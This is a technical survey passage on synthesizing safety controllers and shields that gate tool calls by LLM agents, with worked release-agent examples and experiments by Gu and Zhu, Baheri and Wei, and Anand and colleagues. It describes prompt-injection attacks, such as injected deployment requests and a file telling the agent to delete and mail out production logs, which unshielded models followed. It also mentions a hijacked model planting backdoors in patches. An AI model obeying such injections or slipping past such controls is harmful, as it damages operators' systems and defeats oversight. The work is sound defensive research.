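The new method did well on some benchmarks and poorly on others. On 25 benchmarks without previous values, an older method failed to finish eight within 12 hours, and the new one needed at most two seconds for each. In a simple water tank problem with finite ranges, encoding the numbers as Booleans took 2,738 seconds at a size parameter of 10 and timed out at 100. The new method took 1,222 seconds at 10 and 13 seconds at 100,000, since wider limits left more room for a simple strategy. Rodríguez and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result. On an existing set of benchmarks with previous values, their tool mostly ran out of time or memory, or was slower than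 specialized tools.

A coarser abstraction avoids most of this computation but makes the scaffold refuse more payments. Suppose the graph keeps only three classes of payment: up to $100, up to $500 and larger. The scaffold must count every payment in the first class as $100, so a budget of $1,000 runs out after ten payments of $5. It can avoid this overcounting by keeping the exact total in ordinary code and telling the game only whether the current payment fits the budget. In the game, the environment then freely chooses whether each payment fits, so no strategy can guarantee that some later payment will fit.

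The same approach handles recipients and paths. The requirement "the recipient is the customer who opened the ticket" compares a new value with one from an earlier step. Ordinary code can make that comparison and pass on only the result. The proof does not cover this code, just as it does not cover the validator described earlier. For instance, the code must resolve a file path before comparing it with the permitted folder, because a path can begin in that folder and then lead out of it through "..".

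## What to do when no controller wins

When a requirement is unrealizable, the environment player has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy. A synthesis tool finds it by solving the same game for the environment instead of the system, as *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) explains. The counterstrategy shows how the language model, the tools and the humans can make any scaffold violate the requirement, which usually suggests what to repair.

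Suppose the developers of the release agent, whose rollouts still go live without a further step, write three requirements:

1. No release goes live during a freeze.
2. If the language model keeps proposing *start* and every rollout completes, the release eventually goes live or reaches a human.
3. The scaffold never refuses *escalate*.

The solver reports that no scaffold can meet all three. The counterstrategy needs only three entries:

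| State | The environment player's move |
|---|---|
| I | the language model proposes *start* |
| R | an incident freezes releases |
| RF | the rollout completes |

In an actual session, the language model proposes *start*, and proposes it again whenever the scaffold blocks it. If the scaffold blocks it forever, requirement 2 fails. If the scaffold ever allows it, the incident occurs during the rollout, the release goes live during the freeze, and requirement 1 fails.

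The damage in this session comes from the incident and the completion, not from the language model's proposals. A model working as intended to ship a release would make the same proposals, so a better prompt or a safer model wouldn't help. Gu and Zhu trace the failure of their larger one-phase agent to the same uncontrollable completion.

### Making the explanation smaller

A counterstrategy for a real specification can be too large to read. *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies* (Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, 2009) proposes several ways to simplify it. *Counter Play-Out* presents the counterstrategy as an interactive game in which the engineer plays the system and the tool plays the environment. The engineer always loses eventually, and can see why from the moves that led to the loss.

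The easiest counterstrategy to read is a fixed list of environment moves that works whatever the system does. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for such lists up to a chosen length $k$. With $x_i$ for the environment's moves and $a_i$ for the system's, they ask a solver whether

$$\exists x_0,\dots,x_{k-1}\;\;\forall a_0,\dots,a_{k-1}:\;\; \neg\varphi.$$

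If the scaffold had to allow every *start* in state I, the fixed list *start*, *incident*, *completion* would be enough. Requirement 2 lets the scaffold refuse for a while, so the environment has to observe that the scaffold has allowed a *start* before it triggers the incident. The quantifiers therefore alternate ($\exists x_0\,\forall a_0\,\exists x_1\,\forall a_1 \dots$), because each environment move may depend on the system's earlier moves. The method covers only safety requirements, so requirement 2 would first need a deadline. A search for fixed lists can miss a counterstrategy that has to react to the system. The alternating search finds any counterstrategy that wins within $k$ steps, but if it finds none, a longer one may still exist.

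Developers also need to know which requirements conflict. The tools for *Spectra* (2019), a specification language for synthesis, compute an "unrealizable core", which is a set of requirements that is already unrealizable but becomes realizable if any one of them is dropped. A simple way to find a core is to drop the requirements one at a time and leave out each one whose absence doesn't change the verdict. For the release agent:

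- Without requirement 3, the remaining two are still unrealizable, so it isn't part of the core.
- Without requirement 1, the scaffold wins by allowing everything.
- Without requirement 2, it wins by refusing every *start*.

The core is therefore requirements 1 and 2. A specification can have several cores, so the developers have to rerun the solver after each repair.

The repairs below start with those that assume the least about the language model and the outside world.

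### Adding a step that the scaffold can refuse

The counterstrategy works because the scaffold has no say between the start of a rollout and the moment the release goes live. A two-phase rollout gives it one. The infrastructure first installs the new version on servers that receive no users, which is called staging, and a separate *switch* then sends users to it. The game graph gets two new states, S (staged) and SF (staged during a freeze):

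| Move | From → to | Can the scaffold refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| *start* | I → R, F → RF | yes |
| *escalate* | I → E, F → E, SF → E | yes |
| *switch* | S → L, SF → BAD | yes |
| *incident* | I → F, R → RF, S → SF | no |
| *completion* | R → S, RF → SF | no |

The removal algorithm for safety requirements starts with the eight states other than BAD and checks whether an uncontrollable event leads out of them. None does, because the only move into BAD is *switch*, which the controller can refuse. The algorithm stops after one round, and all eight states are winning. The controller refuses only the proposal *switch* in state SF. Every unfinished state has a path to L or E, so the controller is also nonblocking.

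The controller allows *start* in state F, which the developers' original rule blocked. Starting a rollout during a freeze is harmless if the rollout can only end in staging. Developers can still block *start* in F without losing safety.

In Gu and Zhu's two-phase agent, 30 of the 32 reachable states are winning, and the controller has to refuse only one action, publishing during a freeze. This stays true when the test verdict and the human review are uncontrollable, a condition under which their one-phase agent had no safe and nonblocking controller.

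This repair assumes nothing new about the language model, but it requires that staging not affect users. If the installation also changes the production database, the harm may occur at *completion*, which the scaffold still can't block. The switch must also be immediate. A switch that takes ten minutes to move users across is another rollout, which an incident can interrupt.

### Letting the scaffold act without a proposal

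Safety is now settled, but a release can still get stuck. In SF, the language model can propose *switch* forever while the scaffold keeps refusing it. No controller can guarantee that the task eventually finishes, $F(L \vee E)$, in a game where only the language model can take the next step.

The scaffold can take that step itself. Suppose it counts consecutive turns in which the language model's output was empty, invalid or refused, and runs *escalate* after the third. An allowed action resets the counter. The developers also add an *escalate* move from S to E, because the scaffold must be able to hand over wherever it waits for a proposal. The counter pauses during a rollout, when the language model has nothing useful to propose. I, F, S and SF each split into three states, one for each counter value (0, 1 and 2), so the graph grows from nine states to 17.

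Outside the rollout, the language model now gets at most six turns, three before and three after. This bound holds because the graph has no loop of allowed actions. If the agent may also read files, it can read them forever, and every read resets the counter. The scaffold then also needs a limit on total turns, such as the budget of inference calls per run that Gu and Zhu suggest.

The counter limits only the language model's delay, so the proof must still assume that rollouts complete:

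$$G\big((R \vee RF) \rightarrow F\,\mathit{completion}\big).$$

There is no need to assume that the language model answers, because the scaffold can treat a call that times out as an empty proposal. A timer that hands an unfinished rollout to a human after, say, an hour would also remove the need to assume that the rollout finishes. This is safe with a two-phase release because a rollout that finishes late only reaches staging. With a single phase, the release could still go live during a freeze after the hand-over.

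The guarantee is now that each run ends, not that the release goes out. A hijacked language model can waste three turns on each release and send all the releases to a human, who may not have time to review them properly.

How often the budget runs out also depends on what the scaffold refuses, and refusing more can make this less likely. In an example by Gu and Zhu, an agent can reach its goal directly or through a detour. Suppose it proposes the detour half the time and, once there, proposes a forbidden action 99% of the time. The maximally permissive controller allows the detour because entering it is safe. With ten calls, their formulas give a 46% chance that the budget runs out before the task is done. With a stricter controller that refuses the detour, the chance is about 0.1%.

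### Assuming something about the environment

Some requirements depend on people or services that the scaffold can't replace. The support agent in the previous section could answer every request only if someone staffed the help desk infinitely often. The general form is

$$\mathit{assumption} \rightarrow \mathit{guarantee}.$$

An assumption about the environment can make a lost game winnable without changing what the scaffold can do. In their work on counterexample-guided synthesis, Rodríguez and colleagues return to the game that the environment won by playing −1 and then 1. If they assume that the environment's number falls at every step, it can't rise above zero after −1, and the requirement becomes realizable. Rodríguez and Sánchez give a physical example for their robot, the assumption that the slope of the ground changes by at most two levels per step.

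Tools can suggest assumptions that might make a specification realizable. The method in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) computes a counterstrategy and derives candidate assumptions from it. Someone still has to judge whether the assumptions are true. For the one-phase release agent, the assumption "no incident occurs during a rollout" would rule out the counterstrategy, but the rule exists because incidents can occur during a rollout.

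The implication also contains a trap. It is true whenever the assumption is false, so a controller can win by making the assumption false. Suppose the support agent looks up orders in a service that blocks any client making more than 100 calls a minute. The developers assume that the service never blocks the agent:

$$G\,\neg\mathit{blocked} \rightarrow G(a \rightarrow F\,d).$$

A controller can make 101 calls in the first minute, get blocked, and ignore every customer from then on. This controller satisfies the formula, so a correct solver may return it.

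The most direct remedy is to make assumptions only about things that the scaffold can't influence. A solver can test this by checking whether the scaffold has a strategy that forces the assumption to fail. The scaffold has no such strategy against "the desk is staffed infinitely often", because the environment decides who sits at the desk. But it can force "the service never blocks the agent" to fail, so the developers should instead assume only that the service doesn't block clients that stay within the limit, and require the scaffold to stay within it. In work on GR(1), a specification is "well-separated" if the system can never force the environment to break its assumptions.

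A different remedy changes the formula. If $\alpha$ is the assumption and $\psi$ the safety guarantee at each step, developers can replace $G\alpha \rightarrow G\psi$ with

$$\psi\;W\;\neg\alpha.$$

The scaffold must then keep its guarantee until the environment has broken the assumption. This rules out a controller that discloses a customer's order details and then gets itself blocked, but not one that gets itself blocked first and then discloses them. Developers can rule out the second kind too by requiring the controller to always leave the environment a way to keep its assumptions, much as a nonblocking controller always leaves a way to finish.

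Even an honest controller owes nothing once an assumption fails. If the whole specification is on the right of the arrow, one night with nobody at the help desk could in principle release the scaffold from its safety requirements too. It is therefore better to make only the liveness part conditional:

$$G\,\neg\mathrm{BAD} \;\wedge\; \big(\alpha \rightarrow F(L \vee E)\big).$$

### Settling for a weaker goal

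If no believable assumption is strong enough, the developers can still look for a controller that does as well as possible. That phrase has several definitions, and they can produce very different scaffolds.

A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it wins against all the same environments and at least one more. The earlier requirement was that a release eventually goes live, but never before a human has approved it. No scaffold can meet this requirement if the human never answers. A best-effort scaffold waits for the approval and then deploys, so it wins whenever the human and the other players cooperate.

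A best-effort strategy can permit unsafe behavior if the goal includes safety. For the one-phase agent, let the goal be $G\,\neg\mathrm{BAD} \wedge F\,L$. A scaffold that blocks every *start* never achieves it. One that allows *start* in state I achieves it whenever no incident interrupts the rollout, so it dominates the first. In state F the goal can no longer be achieved, so best effort permits anything, including a rollout that goes live during the freeze. Developers can avoid this by first computing the safe controller and then looking for a best-effort strategy among the actions it allows.

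Maximum realizability keeps this separation from the start. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019), in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide a specification into hard requirements, which the controller must meet, and soft ones, which it may relax. A soft requirement $G\varphi$ has these levels, from best to worst:

- $G\varphi$: $\varphi$ always holds.
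- $FG\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds from some point on.
- $GF\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds infinitely often.
- $\varphi$ holds only finitely often.

The method still assumes a fully hostile environment and looks for the controller that can guarantee the best levels against it. Suppose the desk is staffed infinitely often, and the support agent's soft requirement is that no round ever ends with an open request. The best level fails in the first round that has a request, an empty desk and no answer from the language model. The next level requires that such failures eventually stop, and it fails because these rounds can keep occurring. The scaffold can guarantee only the third level, at which it clears all open requests infinitely often.

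Each level is an LTL formula, so the developers can read exactly what the controller guarantees. The guarantee may be weaker than they want, since "infinitely often" permits a wait of any length between occurrences. The method searches only for controllers up to a certain size, which it increases step by step. Dimitrova and colleagues prove that some finite size is enough for an optimal controller, but the bound is usually too large to be practical, so the search may stop at a controller that isn't optimal. Rodríguez and Sánchez mention an extension to LTL modulo theories for cases where a shield is unrealizable.

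Assuming a rational opponent is the largest concession, because the proof then ignores some of the environment's moves. In *Pareto-Rational Verification*, Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022) give the environment a list of objectives and check a fixed system only against Pareto-optimal runs, which are those where no other run possible with this system achieves all the same objectives and at least one more. Their example is a self-driving car at a junction, where the other cars and the traffic lights have objectives such as crossing without an accident. If the objectives are LTL formulas, the check is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking.

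For an agent, one could list "the release is finished" as an objective of the language model. If the scaffold allows some run to finish the release, then a run in which the model proposes nothing forever is not Pareto-optimal. The check ignores such a run, so the hand-over counter seems unnecessary.

However, in this setting a single player makes all the environment's choices, including the incidents. Suppose its only objective is to reach L, and the one-phase scaffold allows every *start*. Some run reaches L, so the check discards every run that ends in BAD, and the scaffold passes. This amounts to assuming that incidents occur only when they do no harm. To avoid this, the modeller would have to keep the incidents hostile and treat only the language model as rational. Even then, the result holds only if the language model has the listed objectives, and an injected instruction may give it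 others.

### Is a hostile language model too pessimistic?

A proof that allows for the worst possible proposal at every turn can rule out scaffolds that would work well in practice, because most language models try to do the task most of the time. Bruyère and colleagues' car example shows that some systems are hard to verify without assuming that others act sensibly. But a language model's usual behaviour is no guide to what it does after an attacker's text has entered its context. For example, the assumption that the model eventually proposes something useful fails when an injected instruction keeps it repeating a refused call.

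The reply is convincing for safety requirements, partly because pessimism restricts the scaffold so little. In the two-phase game, the scaffold refuses one proposal in one state, and it would have to refuse that proposal anyway. In the one-phase game, a perfectly cooperative language model wouldn't have helped, because the incident and the completion were enough to defeat the scaffold.

The objection is stronger for liveness. To guarantee that tasks end even with a hostile language model, a scaffold has to take them away from the model after some limit. If the limit is tight, the scaffold will also take tasks away from a model that would have succeeded on the next try. It seems reasonable to base the limit on how the model normally behaves, because a wrong estimate can cause too many hand-overs or late ones, but never an unsafe release. Gu and Zhu likewise rely on assumptions about the model's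 habits only for termination and wasted calls, not for safety.

Assuming the worst about a language model's proposals doesn't cover everything the model can do if it is hijacked. Gu and Zhu note that it can put a backdoor into a patch, or get a human to approve a malicious one. The release agent would then stage the patch and switch users to it without breaking any rule in the game.

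## Synthesized controllers for tool-calling agents

Few researchers have computed a controller for an agent that calls tools. Most guardrails enforce rules that somebody wrote, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows when that is enough. It proves that a gate that sees every action before it takes effect can enforce exactly the safety requirements whose violations it can recognize. The gate doesn't have to look ahead, because it can refuse whichever action would complete a violation.

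But tools, incidents and humans also make moves, which a scaffold can't block. Many enforcers leave them out. The one in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, for example, adds a tool's result to the record of the call that produced it and counts only the agent's own actions as steps. Gu and Zhu list it among the systems that enforce specified rules, none of which uses a controller computed to stay safe under outcomes it can't block. In October 2026, three groups published work that does compute a controller in advance.

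### Approvals that an action uses up

Gu and Zhu write the game as a Petri net, which consists of places and transitions. Places hold marks, and transitions are the moves of the game. The number $\mathrm{Pre}(p,t)$ is how many marks transition $t$ takes from place $p$, and $\mathrm{Post}(p,t)$ is how many it puts there. The distribution of marks over the places is called the marking, $M$, and it serves as the state of the game. A transition is enabled if every place holds enough marks for it. When it happens, each place changes to

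$$M'(p) = M(p) - \mathrm{Pre}(p,t) + \mathrm{Post}(p,t).$$

A mark can stand for an approval, a unit of a budget, or a lock that only one agent may hold at a time.

Suppose that *approve* puts one mark in the place *approved*, that *start* takes one out, and that no other transition touches this place. After any run,

$$M(\mathit{approved}) = M_0(\mathit{approved}) + \#\mathit{approve} - \#\mathit{start} \;\ge\; 0,$$

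where $M_0$ is the initial marking and # counts how often a transition has happened. The sum can't be negative because a place can't hold fewer than zero marks. If the agent begins with no approvals, it follows that

$$\#\mathit{start} \le \#\mathit{approve}.$$

Each approval can be used only once, so an attacker gains nothing by replaying an old one. The proof uses only the arrows into and out of one place, so it works for any number of approvals and doesn't require searching the states.

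A place that starts with a fixed number of marks can likewise enforce a cap on tool calls or a limit of one rollout per maintenance window. This is enough only if the scaffold can refuse every transition that uses up the marks. It doesn't work for the freeze rule, because an incident can freeze releases at any time. A budget can also run out before the task is finished. To handle these problems, Gu and Zhu compute a supervisor over all the reachable markings, which must be finite in number.

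### Four checks on every proposal

The scaffold runs a proposal $u$ only if it passes four checks:

$$\alpha(u,M) = t \neq \bot \;\;\wedge\;\; V(u,t,M) = 1 \;\;\wedge\;\; t \in \mathrm{En}(M) \;\;\wedge\;\; t \in S(M).$$

The interface $\alpha$ must find one of the agent's own transitions in the text, and the validator $V$ must accept the arguments. The transition must also be enabled in the current marking $M$ (in $\mathrm{En}(M)$) and allowed there by the supervisor (in $S(M)$).

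Two injected instructions show why the last two checks are both necessary. If an attacker injects "deploy now" before the review, the language model may propose *start*, but the transition isn't enabled without an approval mark, however the instruction is worded. If the attacker injects "publish now" when a release is staged but an incident has frozen releases, all the necessary marks are present, and only the supervisor blocks the action.

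The two alternating removals described earlier leave a set of markings that Gu and Zhu call $K^{\uparrow}$. A safe and nonblocking supervisor exists exactly when $M_0 \in K^{\uparrow}$, and the maximally permissive one allows every action that leads into this set. $K^{\uparrow}$ is the unique largest set with the required properties because the union of any two such sets also has them. The union contains no forbidden marking, no uncontrollable event leads out of it, and every marking in it has a path to a finish.

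### What a refusal costs

In classic supervisory control, a disabled event doesn't happen, but when a supervisor refuses a language model's proposal, the model uses another inference call to propose again. Gu and Zhu therefore measure how much a supervisor hinders an agent by the expected number of inference calls until the task ends. By this measure, the maximally permissive supervisor can be a bad choice.

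Their example is the detour from the previous section, which they describe as a room between the start and the goal, where the forbidden action is a fault. The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter the room and then blocks the fault, while the stricter one keeps the agent out of the room.

Let $a$ be the probability that the language model proposes entering when it is at the start, and $b$ the probability that it proposes the fault when it is in the room. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.9$, the costs are:

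- Maximally permissive: the supervisor allows whatever the agent proposes at the start, which takes one call. One run in five enters the room, where only one proposal in ten is acceptable, so leaving takes ten calls on average. The total is $1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3$ calls.
- Stricter: four out of five proposals at the start are acceptable, so the agent needs $1/0.8 = 1.25$ calls.

In general, the maximally permissive supervisor needs $1 + a/(1-b)$ calls, and closing the room needs $1/(1-a)$. As $b$ approaches 1, the first number grows without limit and the second doesn't change. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.999$, the maximally permissive supervisor needs 201 calls. $b$ can be this high when an injected instruction makes the language model repeatedly request the same forbidden action. However, closing the room takes more calls whenever $a$ is larger than $b$.

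### When to refuse a safe action

Let $J(M)$ be the lowest expected cost from marking $M$ that any safe and nonblocking supervisor can achieve. Let $c$ be the cost of an allowed call, which is 1 if we count all inference calls and 0 if we count only refusals. Gu and Zhu prove that the cheapest supervisor allows a safe action from $M$ to $M'$ when

$$c + J(M') \;\le\; 1 + J(M).$$

The left side is the cost of letting the action through, and the right side is the cost of refusing it and waiting for another proposal. In the room example with $c = 1$, the room has $J = 10$ and the start has $J = 1.25$, so the supervisor refuses to let the agent enter. If several supervisors tie for the lowest cost, this rule gives the one that refuses least. A linear program computes $J$ in time polynomial in the number of markings. A supervisor with memory can't achieve a lower cost.

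Like the termination result described earlier, these results require that proposal probabilities depend only on the current marking and don't change after a refusal. Ray studies a related problem for statistical guardrails, which is that data from runs without the guardrail may not predict how the guarded agent will behave once blocking changes later proposals.

The scaffold must also hide which actions it allows, since a language model that could see the list would adjust its proposals to it. The scaffold therefore can't offer the model only the permitted tools, even though doing so might save more calls than the threshold rule does. Gu and Zhu point out that hiding the list also improves security. An attacker can already learn something about the allowed actions from each refusal, but would learn all of them at once from the list.

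The threshold rule only adds refusals, so safety doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. A wrong estimate can still waste many calls. Suppose the true values are $a = 0.99$ and $b = 0.01$, but the developers estimate $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.99$. The rule then closes the room, and the task takes 100 calls on average instead of 2.

### The release agent in full

The complete release agent is a net with 20 places and 18 transitions, in which the tests and the security scan can run in either order.

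Gu and Zhu computed supervisors for five versions. In the three optimistic ones, the supervisor could prevent a rollout from completing. With an abort action and an event that ends a freeze, the optimistic one-phase agent could deploy safely. When completion is uncontrollable, the same net allows no safe deployment. Mislabeling this one event as controllable would therefore have hidden the flaw in the deployment process.

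They then applied the threshold rule to the order of the tests and the scan. Suppose an injected instruction takes effect after the tests have run but before the scan, and the language model then proposes deploying with probability $h$ on each call. Without approval, the scaffold refuses every such proposal, so getting to the scan takes $1/(1-h)$ calls on average.

The alternative is to refuse the tests until the scan is done. While both checks are pending, the language model proposes each with probability 0.425, and once the scan is done it proposes the tests with probability 0.85. This order takes

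$$\frac{1}{0.425} + \frac{1}{0.85} = \frac{60}{17} \approx 3.5$$

calls. It is cheaper when $1/(1-h) > 60/17$, which means $h > 43/60 \approx 0.72$. One extra place is enough to fix the order: the scan puts a mark in it, and the tests take the mark out.

At $h = 0.9$, the premature requests cause an average of 4.4 extra refusals per run under the maximally permissive supervisor. Putting the scan first reduces this to 1.2. At $h = 0.98$, it reduces the average from 24.4 to 1.2. If the language model makes premature requests equally often after either check, changing the order doesn't help.

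Gu and Zhu chose these probabilities for illustration and didn't test a live language model. They simulated prompt injection with a script that proposes the correct next step, except when it proposes a step too early or makes an injected deployment request. They ran 10,000 episodes at each injection rate, and with the four checks there were no unauthorized deployments. With a simulated classifier that recognized most of the injected requests, about 15% of episodes ended in an unauthorized deployment even without injections, because the script sometimes proposed deployment too early.

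This test provides little evidence about synthesis. The missing approval mark stopped all of these requests, and the script contained no incidents, so any supervisor would have scored zero. The test is better evidence for making each action use up its approval.

### Random tools

In Gu and Zhu's game, anything a tool can do may happen at the worst possible moment. The one-phase release agent can therefore never deploy, even if an incident interrupts only one rollout in a thousand. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, still let the language model do its worst, but they treat tool results as random with unknown probabilities. They then bound the probability that a task causes irreversible harm. (The "controller" in their title is the language model. The scaffold's part is a shield.)

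An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent has write permission" or "the agent is in a protected directory". The values of these facts form the abstract state $s$. An action $a$ is a type of tool call. One action, HALT, hands the task to a human and always ends it safely. The shield gives each state a set $D(s)$ of permitted actions, which always includes HALT.

$P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Baheri and Wei assume that nothing in the transcript other than $s$ and $a$ affects this probability. Logs can refute this assumption but can't prove it. They also assume that the tools respond the same way regardless of which language model calls them.

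If $P$ were known, the worst-case risk would follow from a short recursion. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of harm within the next $k$ calls. Then $V_0$ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and in every state where the task is still running,

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

The maximum represents the hostile language model's choice, and the sum averages over the tool's random results. Even if the language model remembers the whole transcript, chooses at random or changes its behaviour over time, it can't exceed this value as long as it can execute only permitted actions.

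### Estimating the tools from logs

In practice $P$ is unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate it from logs of earlier runs. For each state-action pair, they fix a sample size $n$ before looking at the logs and use only the first $n$ results. If they used every result, the sample size would depend on the results themselves, because early results in a run affect which calls come later.

The true probabilities probably differ from the observed frequencies $\hat p$. The method therefore considers every distribution $q$ over the possible results that satisfies

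$$\sum_{s'} |q(s') - \hat p(s')| \;\le\; \beta, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^{k}-2)\,R}{\delta}}.$$

Here $k \ge 2$ is the number of possible results, $R$ is the number of state–action pairs, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true probabilities fall outside at least one of these sets. If a pair has too few observations, its set contains every distribution over the possible results. An action that never appears in the logs is therefore treated as if it always produced its worst possible result. The engineer has to list the possible results, and the guarantee fails if any are missing.

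The recursion now takes a second maximum, over the distributions in the set $C_{s,a}$ for each pair:

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

Computing the inner maximum is easy. It moves up to $\beta/2$ of the probability from the safest results to the most dangerous ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the logs, every language model $\pi$ behind the shield then satisfies

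$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{harm within } T \text{ calls}) \;\le\; \bar V_T(s_0).$$

Suppose the one-phase release agent's *start* either goes well or ends with a release going live during a freeze. The logs contain 4,000 rollouts, of which 40 ended badly, so the observed risk is 1%. With $R = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta/2$ is about 2.7 percentage points, which brings the certified risk to 3.7%. A shield with a 5% risk budget can therefore permit *start*. With only 1,000 rollouts and the same observed risk, the certified risk is 6.5%, so the shield must forbid it.

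To build a shield, the algorithm starts by permitting every action, then removes them one at a time until $\bar V_T(s_0)$ is within the budget. It prioritizes actions that the task rarely needs and whose removal greatly reduces the risk. This always succeeds, since a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk. But the result isn't necessarily the least restrictive shield, and with a risk budget there may not be a unique one. If a task has two optional steps, each with a 3% risk, a 5% budget allows either step but not both.

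### Testing the certificates

Baheri and Wei first used a 7-by-7 grid with known probabilities. The nine cells in the middle were unsafe, the start and goal were in opposite corners, and 16% of moves slipped. They built a shield from 12,000 logged episodes with a risk budget of 10%. The certified upper bound on the risk was 7.2%, while the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%.

The bound was therefore valid but eight times too high, and this caution restricts the agent. The shield forbade 50.5% of the state–action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used all the logged results instead of the first $n$ for each pair. For the same shield, increasing the data from 3,000 to 120,000 episodes lowered the certified risk from 0.189 to 0.023. When shields were built from 100 fresh datasets at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

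The second environment was a simulated file system. The agent had to get confirmation and then write to a production directory. It could cause harm by giving itself write permission there before the confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei compared their shield with four others built from the same logs:

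| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (treats observed frequencies as exact) | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Policy-specific (certifies only the logged agent) | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Count threshold (forbids pairs seen under 10 times) | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The scripted agent succeeded in 99% of episodes with all five. The plug-in shield failed because it treated a hazard absent from the logs as impossible. The new shield's certified risk of zero suggests that it blocked every route to harm, however unlikely. If so, solving a safety game with the same lists of possible results could have produced a similar shield without any logs. The grid is a better test of the probabilistic part.

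They then put the file-system shield in front of seven agents: the scripted one, and Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two temperature settings. Each agent ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file it read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. After a forbidden call the language model could try again, and the fourth refusal in a row ended the episode. Results for five of the agents were:

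| Agent | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended in harm. With 95% confidence, the average unsafe rate is below 0.29%, and the rate for each agent is below 2%. Without a shield, the 7-billion-parameter language model at temperature 0 followed the injected instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes.

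The experiments used very small language models from 2024 and a sandbox with only six kinds of action. The theorem also covers much more capable models, but these experiments can't show whether such a model would find a way to cause harm that the abstract state leaves out.

The 3-billion-parameter language model is an interesting case for Gu and Zhu's cost calculation because its proposals depended on whether it had been refused, even though the abstract state hadn't changed. It usually tried to change permissions before it had confirmation, then went back to get confirmation after a refusal. At temperature 0, the smallest language model always began with the forbidden call too, but it never succeeded.

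### Hostile or random?

| | Gu and Zhu | Baheri and Wei |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | any proposals | any proposals |
| Tool results | any listed result, at the worst moment | random, with fixed but unknown probabilities |
| What people must supply | a Petri net and its uncontrollable events | facts, action types and possible results |
| Use of logs | none needed for safety | estimating the probabilities |
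| Guarantee | no forbidden state is ever reached | a limit on the risk of harm, with confidence $1-\delta$ |
| Length of run | unlimited | at most $T$ executed calls |

A controller that models the tools as random rather than hostile can allow useful actions it would otherwise have to refuse, but the remaining risk adds up over many tasks. If each release has a 1% chance of going live during a freeze, and the releases are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 releases does so is about 63%. A risk limit that seems strict for one task may therefore be far too loose for an agent that performs thousands.

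Randomness also poorly describes anything an attacker can influence. A reviewer's approval, unlike a disk failure, may depend on what the language model wrote. The language model might also start a rollout just after reading an alert about a failing service, when an incident is much more likely than its frequency in the logs would indicate.

In Baheri and Wei's method, an engineer can make this choice separately for each tool. If they ignore the logs for a call and allow every distribution over its possible results, the recursion uses the worst result for that call and estimated probabilities for the others. If they do this for every call, $\bar V_T$ can only be 0 or 1, and the calculation becomes a safety game with a limited number of steps.

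### Starting from a written manual

Both methods need somebody to describe the game. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, generate it from a manual written for employees. In their example, a travel policy requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and requires a successful booking before the session ends. For each route, the rule about checking first becomes

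$$\neg\mathit{booked}\;W\;\mathit{checked}.$$

One language model translates the manual into LTL formulas and separate constraints on the arguments of calls. Another writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not, and a program checks the labels against the formulas. The models revise their work until no disagreements remain or they reach a limit. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence that the translation is correct but doesn't prove it.

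The formulas define a finite game between the agent and its environment. For each position, a synthesis algorithm marks the calls that are unsafe and those that make progress on an open duty. The scaffold blocks unsafe calls and lets the language model choose freely among the rest. When it blocks a call, it returns the rule and a suggested next step, whereas Gu and Zhu's cost calculation requires the scaffold to hide what it allows. The scaffold also prevents the session from ending while a duty is open, up to a limit on the number of calls.

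A synthesized controller doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its task. Anand and colleagues consider a tool call safe if there is still some compliant way to complete the task after it. But an airline could still reject every booking, and the language model could ignore the suggestions.

If developers can change the language model's next-token probabilities, the scaffold can have some influence over which actions the language model proposes, as well as refusing calls. It can rule out tokens that lead only to unsafe tools and make tokens that continue a useful call more likely, with a larger boost each time the language model doesn't choose that call. The scaffold still checks the finished call, because a combination of individually acceptable arguments may be forbidden.

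Unlike Gu and Zhu, Anand and colleagues tested live language models. Suggestions given as text raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks, and from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1 on banking tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks, the share rose only from 23% to 26%.

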